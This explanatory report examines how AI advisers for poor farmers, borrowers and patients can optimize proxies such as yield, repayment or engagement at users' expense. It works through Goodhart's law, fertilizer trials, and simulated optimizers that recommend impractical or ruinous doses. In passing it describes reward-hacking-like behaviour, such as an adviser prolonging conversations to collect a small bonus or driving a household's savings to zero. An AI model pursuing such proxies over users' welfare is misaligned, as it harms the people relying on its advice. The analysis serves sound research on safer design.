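# Proxy objectives in AI systems that advise low-resource farmers, borrowers and patients

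## What is a proxy objective, and how can following one harm the person advised?

AI advisory systems recommend actions to people who often have nobody else to ask. A farmer photographs a damaged maize leaf and gets a diagnosis and a treatment. A shopkeeper gets an offer of a small loan on her phone because a model has estimated that she will repay it. A pregnant woman hears a recorded message about iron tablets. Organizations build these systems to raise something countable, such as yield, repayment or the number of calls listened to. The people who follow the advice have broader goals, such as having money left after costs, food in a bad year and good health. The countable quantity is a proxy objective. Raising it can help users, but it can also leave them worse off than before they got the advice.

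Krishna (2026), in *From agents to algorithms*, a study from the international maize and wheat research center CIMMYT, counts more than 60 AI-based advice tools for farmers in use or on trial across India and sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports that such tools in India answer questions about crops, pests, weather, markets and government support. Most share a simple design. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five prototypes from Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Each has an interface (a voice line, WhatsApp or an app) that turns speech into text, translates it and speaks the reply, and a reasoning component that includes a large language model.

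Low cost explains much of the interest. Krishna puts conventional extension, in which trained agents advise farmers in person, at about US$30 per farmer, earlier digital services such as text messages and recorded calls at US$3, and AI at US$0.30. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* estimates a smaller saving, from around $5 per farmer a year to under $1 for services that mix AI with human advisers. But it also gives $1.50 as the current cost of delivery, most of it for registering farmers and getting them to adopt the service. All these figures divide spending by the number of farmers served, so they don't show how much it costs to help a farmer. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) instead reports the cost of each change of practice by a farmer, which was about $3.50 with the nonprofit Digital Green's farmer-to-farmer videos, compared with about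 $35 before.

An AI adviser with a flawed objective may still be better than what a farmer had before, so any fair test has to compare the two. Krishna reports that government extension workers reached under 10 percent of Indian farm households in 2018–19, and Pethe reports that Kenya has roughly one public officer for every 5,000 farmers. Many farmers turn to shops that sell seed and pesticide, whose income depends on what they recommend.

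Farmers' use of digital services varies a good deal. Digital Green's chatbot has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, and the Indian government's Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot about subsidy payments, has resolved more than 8.2 million queries, according to the World Bank. But in many sub-Saharan countries fewer than 10 percent of farmers use any digital agricultural technology. By a looser measure, use is higher in Nigeria, where two in five of 1,374 farmers surveyed had used a digital farming service at least once in the main season of 2023–24, according to the research firm 60 Decibels. In Krishna's survey of 2,068 smallholders in Bihar and Odisha, 86 percent of men and 39 percent of women had a mobile phone, and about 99 percent had never received digital training. Many of these farmers are low-resource users, meaning people with little cash, savings, schooling,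 connectivity or alternative advice, whom one bad recommendation can seriously harm.

This report covers loan offers and health calls alongside farm advice because they also propose a specific action to a person. A loan offer on a phone proposes borrowing a certain amount immediately at a certain price. The lender's model determines who sees the offer and how large it is, and a borrower may reasonably read approval as a sign that the debt is manageable. A health call proposes taking a tablet or visiting a clinic. In each case an organization uses data to select an action for someone and records what it can measure, while that person bears the consequences. Some services combine advice and finance. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025), a case study from the mobile operators' trade association, describes how the Nigerian service Crop2Cash offers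 smallholders both AI advice and financial services. Automated lending reached large numbers of people well before chatbots did. M-Shwari, a Kenyan savings and loan service on mobile phones, gained more than 10 million accounts in two years, 4.5 million of them active, according to AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* (2025).

### From accuracy to welfare

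A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that designers build a system to raise, in place of what its users need. Welfare is how well a user's life goes by the user's own standards. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers approximate it with income, consumption, health or reported wellbeing. These are also proxies, though they are closer to welfare than yield or minutes of use. Resilience is a household's ability to get through a bad season or shock without lasting loss, such as having to sell the ox that pulls its plough. One good year's income can hide a lack of resilience, since two families who earn the same this year may fare very differently in a drought.

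The usual proxy in machine learning is accuracy, and Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show how much that choice assumes. They write social welfare as an average over people,

E[ w(x) · u(x, y; π) ],

where π is the policy that allocates some scarce resource, u is the benefit to a person with features x and outcome y, and w(x) is a welfare weight, the number that says how much that person's gain counts. Accuracy is the special case in which everyone has the same weight and everyone gains exactly 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. For a farmer this is an odd assumption, since a correct answer about a harmless leaf spot is worth far less to her than a correct answer about the pest that would take the crop. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to find students whom extra help would get through an exam.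 The model can be accurate while the chosen students turn down the place, or while passing does little for those who take it.

Several steps separate a correct answer from an improvement in the user's life. The Generative AI Evaluation Playbook, a guide from The Agency Fund, IDinsight and the Center for Global Development, sorts these steps into levels. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* starts with whether the AI performs as intended, followed by whether the product engages and retains users, and then whether it affects their thoughts, feelings and behavior. The last level, according to The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, is whether access to the product improves human development outcomes. Evaluators also need to measure household welfare, because an outcome such as yield or repayment can improve while the household becomes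 worse off.

Pethe's illustration of a Kenyan maize farmer shows how one measure can improve without improving the next. The farmer sends a photograph, and the app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate crops (accuracy). She asks in Kikuyu about her options (engagement). But she cannot afford the chemical the app recommends, so she does not use it. Suppose instead that she borrows money and sprays. Her behavior changes and her harvest is larger, but if the spray and the interest come to $40 and the rescued maize sells for $30, she is $10 poorer even though every measure before the last has improved.

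Evidence gets scarcer toward the far end of this chain. According to the Center for Global Development, technical teams tend to focus on product performance and overlook impact. FCDO's *The use of artificial intelligence in food and agriculture systems*, an evidence summary on a British government research site, found that most studies rely on simulation or modelling and that few causal evaluations have been done in the field. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) places AI for development roughly where development economics was in the 1990s, with many pilots and little proof that they do better than what people would otherwise have had. Economists responded to that shortage with randomized trials, which use chance to decide who receives a service so that researchers can attribute later differences in outcome to it.

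*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, a research network that did much to spread randomised trials, advises funders to match the evaluation to the product's stage and not to demand impact studies too early. This is sensible for a helpline that still gives pregnant women wrong answers, but it also means that a team may tune a product for accuracy and engagement for a long time before anyone learns whether it helps users.

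Rewarding an intermediate step can even stop a system from reaching the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a small model in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, useful only as a stage, or move on to the terminal goal that the designer wants. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary, unrewarded state. If the proxy gives even a little reward for the instrumental goal, then in some versions of the model the policy with the highest average reward stays at that goal and never moves on. By the same logic, an adviser whose objective includes a small bonus for each conversation could score best by prolonging conversations. The result shows that this can happen in a stylized model; how often real reward functions have this shape is an empirical question.

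### Four ways a proxy fails

The simplest way a proxy objective fails is by leaving out something that matters to the person advised. An adviser that maximizes yield recommends another bag of fertilizer even when the bag costs more than the extra grain is worth. The factors designers leave out are often ones that no one records, such as a family's unpaid labor or the condition of the soil in three years.

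A proxy can also predict an outcome when the adviser needs to know how much an action would change it. A clinic that phones the patients most likely to finish their tablets will mostly phone people who would have finished anyway. Suppose one patient has a 90 percent chance of finishing with or without a call, while a call raises another patient's chance from 30 percent to 60 percent. Ranking patients by predicted completion puts the first patient ahead of the second, though only the second benefits from a call. Economists use the term "treatment effect" for the difference an action makes to a person, compared with what would have happened without it. Even a very accurate forecast of who finishes cannot be used to estimate this difference unless someone has also observed similar patients who got no call. Similarly, a credit score may identify people who repay without identifying people whom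 a loan helps.

Some proxy objectives track the average outcome and ignore how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose one seed yields ten bags in a good year and two in a bad one, while a hardier seed yields six and five. If good and bad years are equally common, the averages are 6 and 5.5 bags, so a system that scores seeds by average yield recommends the first. A family that plants it, needs four bags to eat, and has no way to store or insure will go short every bad year. The system ignores this downside risk, meaning the chance and size of bad outcomes, even though its yield measure is accurate and its data complete. Farmers appear to want this information. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* reports that including the expected spread of returns in fertilizer advice led more farmers to follow it, though following advice is a behavior and doesn't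 show that the farmers were better off.

Finally, a proxy can stop tracking welfare once a system optimizes it heavily. The first bags of fertilizer on a nutrient-poor field may raise both yield and income, but the tenth may only add to the farmer's debt. This failure is the hardest to catch in advance because the proxy works at first.

### A household with ten units

In this example, an adviser's recommendations first help a household and then harm it. The household divides 10 units of money between crop inputs, y, and savings, s, and its welfare is √y + √s. The square roots mean that each additional unit of either good adds less welfare than the one before. The household starts with 2 units in inputs and 8 in savings. The adviser's only objective is to maximize y, so it repeatedly recommends moving money from savings to inputs, and the household complies.

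| Inputs (y) | Savings (s) | Welfare (√y + √s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Mild optimization of the proxy helps the household because it starts out underinvesting. At (2, 8), moving a little money from savings to inputs adds twice as much welfare as it removes. Welfare peaks at (5, 5). Strong optimization pushes the household past that point, where every further transfer lowers welfare. At (8, 2) welfare is back to its starting level, and at (10, 0) it is about a quarter below it. Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises welfare by 0.23, while the last unit moved, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), lowers it by 0.84.

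A pilot that followed the household only from (2, 8) to (4, 6) would have missed this. Researchers would have seen inputs double and welfare rise by 0.21, nearly all the benefit available, with both rising at every observation. The adviser's own score, y, climbs steadily from 2 to 10, so the harm doesn't show up there either. A neighbor who starts at (6, 4) loses welfare from the first recommendation onward, so the same advice can help one family and harm another, depending on savings that the adviser does not observe.

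### Origins in economics and AI research

The general observation is known as Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Both are adages more than theories, and they cover several mechanisms, of which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

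The regressional variant comes from noise. If the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, then choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for merit and partly for luck. An agronomist who tests a hundred fertilizer blends and recommends the top performer should expect it to do worse next time. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to counter, since a statistician can shrink the estimates to allow for luck. In the extremal variant, optimization moves the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between M and G, as when the household went beyond the pilot's (4, 6).

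Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without teaching anything. Similarly, a health service that moves its calls to the hour when people pick up may increase listening without changing anyone's health. Adversarial Goodhart arises when other people respond to the measure with aims of their own. Borrowers who learn that frequent phone top-ups raise their credit score can buy airtime more often in small amounts, which makes top-ups a worse predictor of repayment. The traditional example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, a story Manheim and Garrabrant repeat while expressing doubt about whether it happened.

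*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines the case where the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the law is weak, meaning that pushing the measure higher still tends to raise the goal, but by less than it seems. If the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the law is strong, and among the very top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. For an adviser that searches over many possible recommendations, the average size of its errors therefore matters less than the size of the rare large ones. A test on a few hundred typical questions measures the average well but may include none of the rare large errors.

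Economists had studied a closely related problem in the workplace. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker divides attention among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total. A higher reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the rest. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in writing and speaking. Another is a factory worker paid per item who makes more goods of lower quality or neglects the machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance, even when good measures of some tasks exist. In general, the harder it is to measure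 the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should be.

The argument applies to advisory systems in two ways. A household's money and labor are limited, as a worker's attention is, so advice that increases one use of them reduces another. The developers also respond to incentives. Krishna reports that founders of farm-technology companies name cost per active user as their binding constraint and depend on philanthropy to serve smallholders. A company whose next grant depends on active users has reason to prioritize activity, whatever its staff want for farmers. A fixed wage works less well as a remedy here, because an optimization algorithm needs an objective to run, whereas a teacher on a flat salary generally keeps teaching.

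Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an AI system whose objective covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but all of them draw on limited resources. Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. In the household example, savings go to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this need not be a disaster on its own, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable.

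Their main theorem is the stronger result that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, however low. It holds only under certain conditions, which people sometimes leave out when they cite it.

- The objective never changes, and the system pushes it all the way to its limit.
- The set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level is compact. Loosely, a large enough move in any direction ends somewhere impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to ensure this, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, that the value of a further gain relative to its resource cost eventually falls toward zero, and that the resource cost itself never does.
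- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

The third condition matters a great deal for poor households. In the ten-unit example, savings cannot go below zero, so welfare never drops below 3.16. If savings have a higher floor, such as 3 units that the household cannot touch, the same adviser has to stop at (7, 3), where welfare is 4.38 and the household is still better off than at the start. If logarithms replace the square roots, so that running out of savings is ruinous, welfare falls without limit as savings approach zero. Insurance, a cash reserve or relatives with money to lend can all act as floors. Low-resource users are by definition short of these, so an objective that does little damage among richer users may do serious damage among them.

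The theorem allows for early gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Whichever two of the four they put in the objective, overall utility rises at first and later falls. The same paper proves that the decline is avoidable under other assumptions. A system that can hold every omitted attribute constant turns gains in the proxy into gains for the person. So does one that wastes no resources, moves slowly, and has an objective that a human keeps revising to cover whatever currently matters most. For the household, this second approach means maximizing inputs from (2, 8), then reviewing the objective before reaching (5, 5). Someone has to be able to see the savings as well as the inputs, and to change the objective or switch the system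 off in time. An operator whose records contain only what farmers spent on inputs and what they harvested cannot tell when to intervene.

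## Does advice that raises yields raise farmers' incomes?

Fertilizer advice is unusually well suited to comparing a proxy objective with something closer to welfare, because researchers can weigh the harvest and price the inputs on the same field. An adviser that maximizes yield and one that maximizes income will often both tell a farmer who uses no fertilizer to start, but they differ over the dose. Nitrogen, one of the main nutrients in fertilizer, has diminishing returns, meaning that each additional kilogram adds less grain than the one before. The price of each kilogram stays the same.

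### The most productive dose and the most profitable one

Take an invented maize field whose yield, in kilograms per hectare, is

1,500 + 12N − 0.04N²,

where N is the nitrogen applied, also in kilograms per hectare. Maize sells for $0.25 a kilogram, nitrogen costs $1.50 a kilogram, and the farmer has no other costs. At any dose, one more kilogram of nitrogen adds about 12 − 0.08N kilograms of maize. The first therefore adds about 12 kg, worth $3. The seventy-fifth adds about 6 kg, worth the $1.50 it cost, and the hundred-and-fiftieth adds almost nothing.

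| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Cost of nitrogen | Income after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | $0 | $375 |
| 30 | 1,824 | $45 | $411 |
| 75 | 2,175 | $112.50 | $431 |
| 120 | 2,364 | $180 | $411 |
| 150 | 2,400 | $225 | $375 |

An adviser that maximizes yield recommends 150 kg of fertilizer. The harvest grows by 60 percent, but the farmer ends the season with $375, the same as she would have had with no fertilizer. An adviser that maximizes profit recommends 75 kg, which leaves her with $431. Going from 75 kg to 150 kg costs another $112.50 and adds only $56 worth of maize.

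The best dose also depends on how much cash the farmer has. Doses of 30 kg and 120 kg give the same income, but the larger one requires four times as much money before planting. If she has to borrow at 20 percent for the season, her best dose falls to 60 kg, and the yield-maximizing dose leaves her with $330, which is $45 less than if she had ignored the advice. *Economically Optimal Rate for Nutrient Application to Maize*, a study from Ghana, found the same pattern in real fields. Net returns to nitrogen generally fell once the dose passed the economic optimum, and the study notes that farmers short of money can benefit from the higher returns at low doses.

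The gap between the two advisers' doses depends on prices. Let r be the number of kilograms of maize it takes to buy one kilogram of nitrogen. On the invented field, the most profitable dose is (12 − r)/0.08 kg. Here r is 6, which gives 75 kg. If nitrogen were nearly free, r would be close to zero and the most profitable dose would be close to the yield-maximizing dose of 150 kg, so advice that aimed for the highest yield would do the farmer almost no harm.

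### Kenya's official maize package

Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended that maize farmers plant hybrid seed and apply fertilizer at planting and again when the plants were knee-high. Agronomists call a standard official recommendation like this, issued for a whole region before the season, a package of practices. On experimental farms, fertilizer and hybrid seed had raised yields by 40 to 100 percent. Yet in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya, fewer than a quarter of farmers had used fertilizer in the previous year. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008), in *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, tested whether fertilizer would have been profitable for the farmers who weren't using it.

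The field trials began in 2000 and ran over six growing seasons, with farmers picked at random from lists of school parents. On each farm, a field officer measured out three small adjacent plots, and treatments were assigned to them at random. In the early trials, one plot got only the later dose of fertilizer, another got the full official package, and on the third the farmer used traditional seed and no fertilizer. Later trials compared a quarter, a half and a whole teaspoon (the official dose) of fertilizer per planting hole. A nonprofit paid for the inputs, and its staff helped apply them and weighed the maize.

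| Treatment | Average yield gain | Average return over the season | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Full official package | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a share of that cost. A return of −38.9 percent means that 100 shillings of seed and fertilizer produced about 61 shillings of extra maize. The full package had the highest yield and the worst return of the four options, so a system that ranked them by yield would have recommended the one that lost farmers the most money.

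Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. The loss on the full package is almost four times its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain from half a teaspoon is only about twice its standard error. The average for a quarter teaspoon is too imprecise to show whether that amount is a good investment, and the small loss on a whole teaspoon is consistent with breaking even.

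Duflo and colleagues valued maize at its high price just before the next harvest, when it is scarce, because most of these families run out and have to buy. A farmer who sold right after harvest would have done worse with every dose. They also left out the cost of labor, since farmers reported no extra weeding on the fertilized plots. Even so, half a teaspoon of fertilizer was clearly worthwhile. Across an average maize holding of just under an acre, it would add about 1,100 shillings a season, more than a month's farm wages, to a crop worth about 8,000.

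Recommended packages do not always lose money in western Kenya. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, studied newer fertilizer packages for maize and soybean with 336 farmers in Siaya County. They report the value of the extra crop divided by the cost of the inputs, so anything below 1 is a loss. By that measure, the half teaspoon in Busia returns 1.36 and the official package 0.61. The Siaya maize package returned 3.9, although that figure excludes labor, which tends to cost more on fertilized plots.

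Laajaj and colleagues then estimated what the same packages would return to an ordinary farmer. Agronomists often correct their figures for missing plants and drop plots that failed, and farmers tend to look after a trial plot better than their other fields. After the researchers adjusted for these practices and for differences in soil and farmers, the maize package still returned 4.2 times its cost. The soybean package, which had looked like a much better investment than maize, fell from 12.5 times its cost to 0.6, so it lost money on average. An AI adviser that learns from published trial yields could overstate returns in the same way, even if its designers subtract every cost correctly.

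### Free fertilizer for rice farmers in Mali

The Kenyan trials held farming practice nearly constant, which isolates the effect of fertilizer but does not show how farmers respond when they get more of it. Beaman, Karlan and colleagues (*Profitability of Fertilizer*, 2013) studied 383 women growing rice in 23 villages in southern Mali. They gave 135 women the full recommended amount of fertilizer for their plot, 123 half, and 125 none. The women could use the fertilizer as they liked and, apart from a 30-minute explanation, had no training or supervision.

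The value of the rice harvest rose by 31 percent with the full amount of fertilizer and by 17 percent with half. Profit didn't measurably rise in either group. With the full amount, the average harvest was worth about 11,000 CFA francs more, but the women used about 11,500 francs more in inputs, counting the free fertilizer at its market value. They also spent more on herbicide and hired labor, presumably because a more heavily fertilized field was worth more care. The women in the trial didn't lose money, since they got the fertilizer free. Counting it at market value shows what a woman who bought the same inputs could have expected.

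The estimate is imprecise. For the full amount, the 90 percent confidence interval for the return on the extra inputs runs from −48 to +46 percent, which includes the 36 percent that Duflo and colleagues found for their best dose. The Malian trial therefore can't rule out a substantial profit, but it does show that a large and statistically significant rise in output can come with no detectable rise in profit. Beaman and colleagues add that if a trial of this size can't detect the effect on profit, a single farmer experimenting on her own plot will find it very hard to learn which dose is profitable.

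The trial's profit results also depend heavily on which costs are counted. If fertilizer is the only cost, the full amount raises profit by an estimated 2,936 francs. If herbicide, hired labor and other purchases are included, it lowers profit by an estimated 116 francs. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the first would favor recommending fertilizer and the second would not. Counting family labor changes the level of profit even more. Women who received no fertilizer made an average of about 23,000 francs from their rice, but this becomes a loss of about 1,200 francs if their family's roughly 60 days of work are valued at 400 francs a day. A system built to maximize "profit" could use any of these measures, and the choice would affect whether it recommended a practice that needs another week of weeding.

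### Agri-SAGE, an adviser that maximizes yield

Two systems from one group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru show how the choice of target affects the advice AI systems give. Both combine large language models with APSIM, a widely used computer model that simulates daily crop growth from soil, weather and farming practice. Every result below comes from APSIM simulations, not from real farmers or fields.

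*Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, July 2026) uses grain yield as the objective. A language model reads research papers and official guidance, then proposes a plan for the whole season, including sowing date, fertilizer, irrigation, mulch and tillage. The crop simulator APSIM runs the plan and returns the yield and measures of water and nitrogen shortage. The model revises the plan and tries again, up to four times. The paper tests three ways of prompting the model in simulations of maize in Mandya, a semi-arid district of Karnataka, using weather from 2015 to 2024. The official package of practices averaged 8,110 kg/ha, while the three methods averaged 9,002, 9,045 and 9,262 kg/ha, gains of 11 to 14 percent.

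In the simulated drought of 2019, all three versions of the adviser produced higher yields than the official package, which produced 7,022 kg/ha. One version recommended tilling 5,000 kg/ha of organic manure deep into the soil so that the ground would hold more water, and its yield was 7,988 kg/ha. Another recommended a thick mulch and a different fertilizer, and its yield was 8,168 kg/ha. The third recommended sowing a month earlier so that the crop would mature before the drought, and its yield was 8,825 kg/ha.

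The highest-yielding plan may also have been the cheapest, since sowing early requires no purchase, but the objective did not include cost. If the manure had produced one more kilogram of grain than early sowing, the system would have chosen the manure at any price. The extra 966 kg of grain in the manure plan would be worth about $1,000 at the price the same group used in its next paper. The plan would therefore break even only if manure, transport and tillage together cost less than about $0.20 per kilogram of manure.

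Agri-SAGE has some protection against unaffordable advice. It draws on packages from local agricultural universities, which Balasubramaniam and colleagues expect to limit its plans to inputs that farmers can get and afford. But this guidance affects only what the language model proposes, not how the simulator scores a plan. Balasubramaniam and colleagues write that the objective should be extended to input costs, profit margins and environmental measures, and that the system still needs validation in the field.

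### Agri-SCHOLAR, an adviser that maximizes profit

The group's next system made that change. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, score each plan per hectare as

R = revenue − production cost − sustainability penalty.

Revenue is the simulated yield times the price of grain. Production cost covers fertilizer, irrigation water and a day's wage each time the farmer fertilizes or irrigates. The sustainability penalty puts a price on five kinds of damage: waterlogging, more nitrogen than the crop can use, water draining below the roots, nitrogen leaching out with it, and loss of carbon from the soil.

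Agri-SAGE refined its plans using the actual weather of the entire season, which no farmer knows at sowing. Agri-SCHOLAR gives up that advantage and decides one week at a time. It combines the weather so far with a seven-day forecast, and fills in the rest of the season with the record of a similar past year. A language model sets sensible limits on fertilizer and water for that stage. An optimizer then searches within those limits, simulating each candidate plan through to harvest, and issues only the current week's action.

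Charan and colleagues simulated 11 maize seasons, from 2015 to 2025, in one irrigated and one rainfed region of South Asia. The dollar figures use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices and gives much larger amounts than market exchange rates would.

| Region | Plan | Average yield (kg/ha) | Average profit after penalties ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated | Official package | 6,478 | 5,959 |
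| Irrigated | Agri-SCHOLAR | 7,461 | 7,025 |
| Rainfed | Official package | 5,909 | 5,715 |
| Rainfed | Agri-SCHOLAR | 7,235 | 7,037 |

Yield rose by 15.2 percent in the irrigated region and 22.4 percent in the rainfed one. Charan and colleagues report profit gains of 17.2 and 22.8 percent, slightly below what their averages imply. Yield and profit were both higher than under the official package in every season.

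Most of the extra profit came from extra grain. In the irrigated region, the additional grain was worth $1,023 per hectare and the penalties fell by $228, while production costs rose by $186. In the rainfed region, the additional grain was worth $1,378, costs rose by $64, and the penalties barely changed. The system was set to maximize profit, and its advice led to higher input spending and larger harvests than the official package, so the profit and yield targets largely coincided here.

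Prices help explain why. Charan and colleagues value grain at $1.04 a kilogram and nitrogen at $0.65, a price that reflects India's fertilizer subsidy. A kilogram of nitrogen therefore costs the same as 0.6 kg of grain, compared with 6 kg in the invented example. At their prices, the most profitable dose on the invented field would be 142 kg, and applying 150 kg would reduce the farmer's profit by the value of about 2.4 kg of grain. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about places where fertilizer is expensive relative to the crop. The study also did not include a version of Agri-SCHOLAR that maximizes yield alone, which would have measured the gap directly.

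The farmer's own gain is smaller than the profit figures, because they include penalties for drainage and leaching that she does not pay. Without the penalties, her profit in the irrigated region rises by about $837, or 13 percent, slightly less than the rise in yield. Some of the penalized damage will affect her later through poorer soil, so it would also be wrong to leave it out entirely.

The absolute yields are also a reason for caution. Charan and colleagues estimate the cost of a failed crop using a government forecast that put India's maize yield for 2023–24 at about 3,700 kg/ha. Agri-SCHOLAR's simulated average is twice that, and even the official package's simulated yield is far above the forecast. Charan and colleagues plan to check the simulator against field trials and to run pilots with farmers.

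### What the optimizer did with looser limits

Charan and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. They kept the simulator, reward and optimizer the same and changed only the limits on each week's fertilizer and water. The test covered the irrigated region over the same 11 seasons.

| Limits on each action | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) | Production cost ($/ha) | Penalty ($/ha) |
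|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weekly by the language model | 7,461 | 7,025 | 470 | 267 |
| Loose: one fixed range all season | 7,615 | 7,200 | 401 | 321 |
| None | 7,083 | 1,683 | 4,451 | 1,234 |

In the first step they replaced the language model's weekly limits with a single fixed range for each action, based on the official package. The reward went up, with average profit rising by 2.5 percent and costs falling by 15 percent, although the environmental penalty rose by 20 percent. But some of the plans made little sense on a farm. In week 8 of the 2024 season the optimizer set a dose of 2.8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, too little to spread evenly and hardly worth a day's work. In 2019 it applied 190 kg/ha at planting, when seedlings have almost no roots to take it up. Putting that much urea near germinating seed also risks ammonia injury, which APSIM doesn't penalize. The reward had no term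 for whether a dose suited the crop's stage or whether anyone could apply it, so it didn't penalize the plans for these problems.

Charan and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss the higher profit as an artifact of the simulator. The loose limits produced the higher profit in 7 of the 11 seasons, and in 2016 and 2025 they added more than 3,000 kg/ha of simulated grain. Tiny doses and heavy early ones may not explain differences that large, and the language model's limits could have been too tight in those years. But in 2017 the loose limits cut profit by almost half. Only a field trial could show how much of the difference is real.

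In the second step they removed the upper limits. Production costs rose more than ninefold, profit fell by 76 percent, and four of the 11 seasons ended in a loss. In 2019, the worst season, the optimizer applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 mm of irrigation in a single week at sowing. The official package uses 150 kg of nitrogen in a whole season. The plan was supposed to earn about $6,400 per hectare in the weather the system had assumed. In the actual weather, more than half the nitrogen leached out of the soil and the season ended with a loss of $2,887. The yield was 6,927 kg/ha, the same as with either set of limits.

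The reward was only partly to blame for this result, although it looks like the runaway optimization of a bad proxy. The reward counted the cost of the nitrogen and the leaching, and it scored the result as a heavy loss once the real weather was known. The optimizer had planned for the wrong weather. It probably also searched badly, since it tried only about 90 plans at the start of a season across an unlimited range of doses. The impractical doses under loose limits are a clearer case of a flawed objective, because the reward rated them highly even after the season was over. The language model's limits helped with both problems, and limits on actions are a common safeguard for systems whose objective may be wrong.

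### Digital advice on real farms

A randomized trial of RiceAdvice in Nigeria offers firmer evidence that yield and profit can rise together. RiceAdvice is a phone app that recommends which fertilizers to apply to a rice field, how much and when. Its stated target is still yield, but according to AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice*, an extension worker and the farmer choose that target based on her budget and current harvest. It is usually about a tonne per hectare above what she normally gets. The app asks about 20 questions, including what local fertilizers cost and what unmilled rice sells for.

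The trial ran in 2016 and 2017 with 700 households in 35 villages in Kano State. Researchers randomly assigned 17 villages to the government's standard fertilizer advice, 13 to advice from the app, and 5 to the app's advice plus all the fertilizer it recommended, free. *One size fits all?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2020) reports that the app's advice alone raised yield by 7 percent and profit by 10 percent, with no increase in the total amount of fertilizer. According to AfricaRice, those gains came to 250 kg of rice and $120 per hectare. With free fertilizer, yield rose by 20 percent and profit, net of the fertilizer's cost, rose by 23 percent, though these estimates are based on only five villages.

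Profit could rise faster than yield because the advice improved how farmers used fertilizer without making them buy more. The three groups used similar amounts on average, but farmers with the app adjusted the balance between urea and compound fertilizer and applied the compound fertilizer earlier. On the invented maize field, this would be like raising the whole yield curve without changing the dose. The farmer gets more grain for the same money, so an adviser that maximizes yield and one that maximizes profit would both recommend the change. Their advice conflicts when extra yield requires extra spending.

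A newer version of the app has larger reported gains. Ibrahim, Thomas and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Riceadvice lite*, compared it with farmers' usual practice in six West African countries and found yields 1.2 tonnes per hectare higher (53 percent) and profits $153 higher (52 percent). In each country, however, the percentage gain in profit is within about a point of the gain in yield, and each extra tonne of rice adds between $116 and $126 in profit. Costs on real farms are rarely so uniform across countries. The pattern suggests that the profit figures were calculated from yield using a nearly fixed margin per tonne. If so, they can't show whether profit and yield diverged anywhere.

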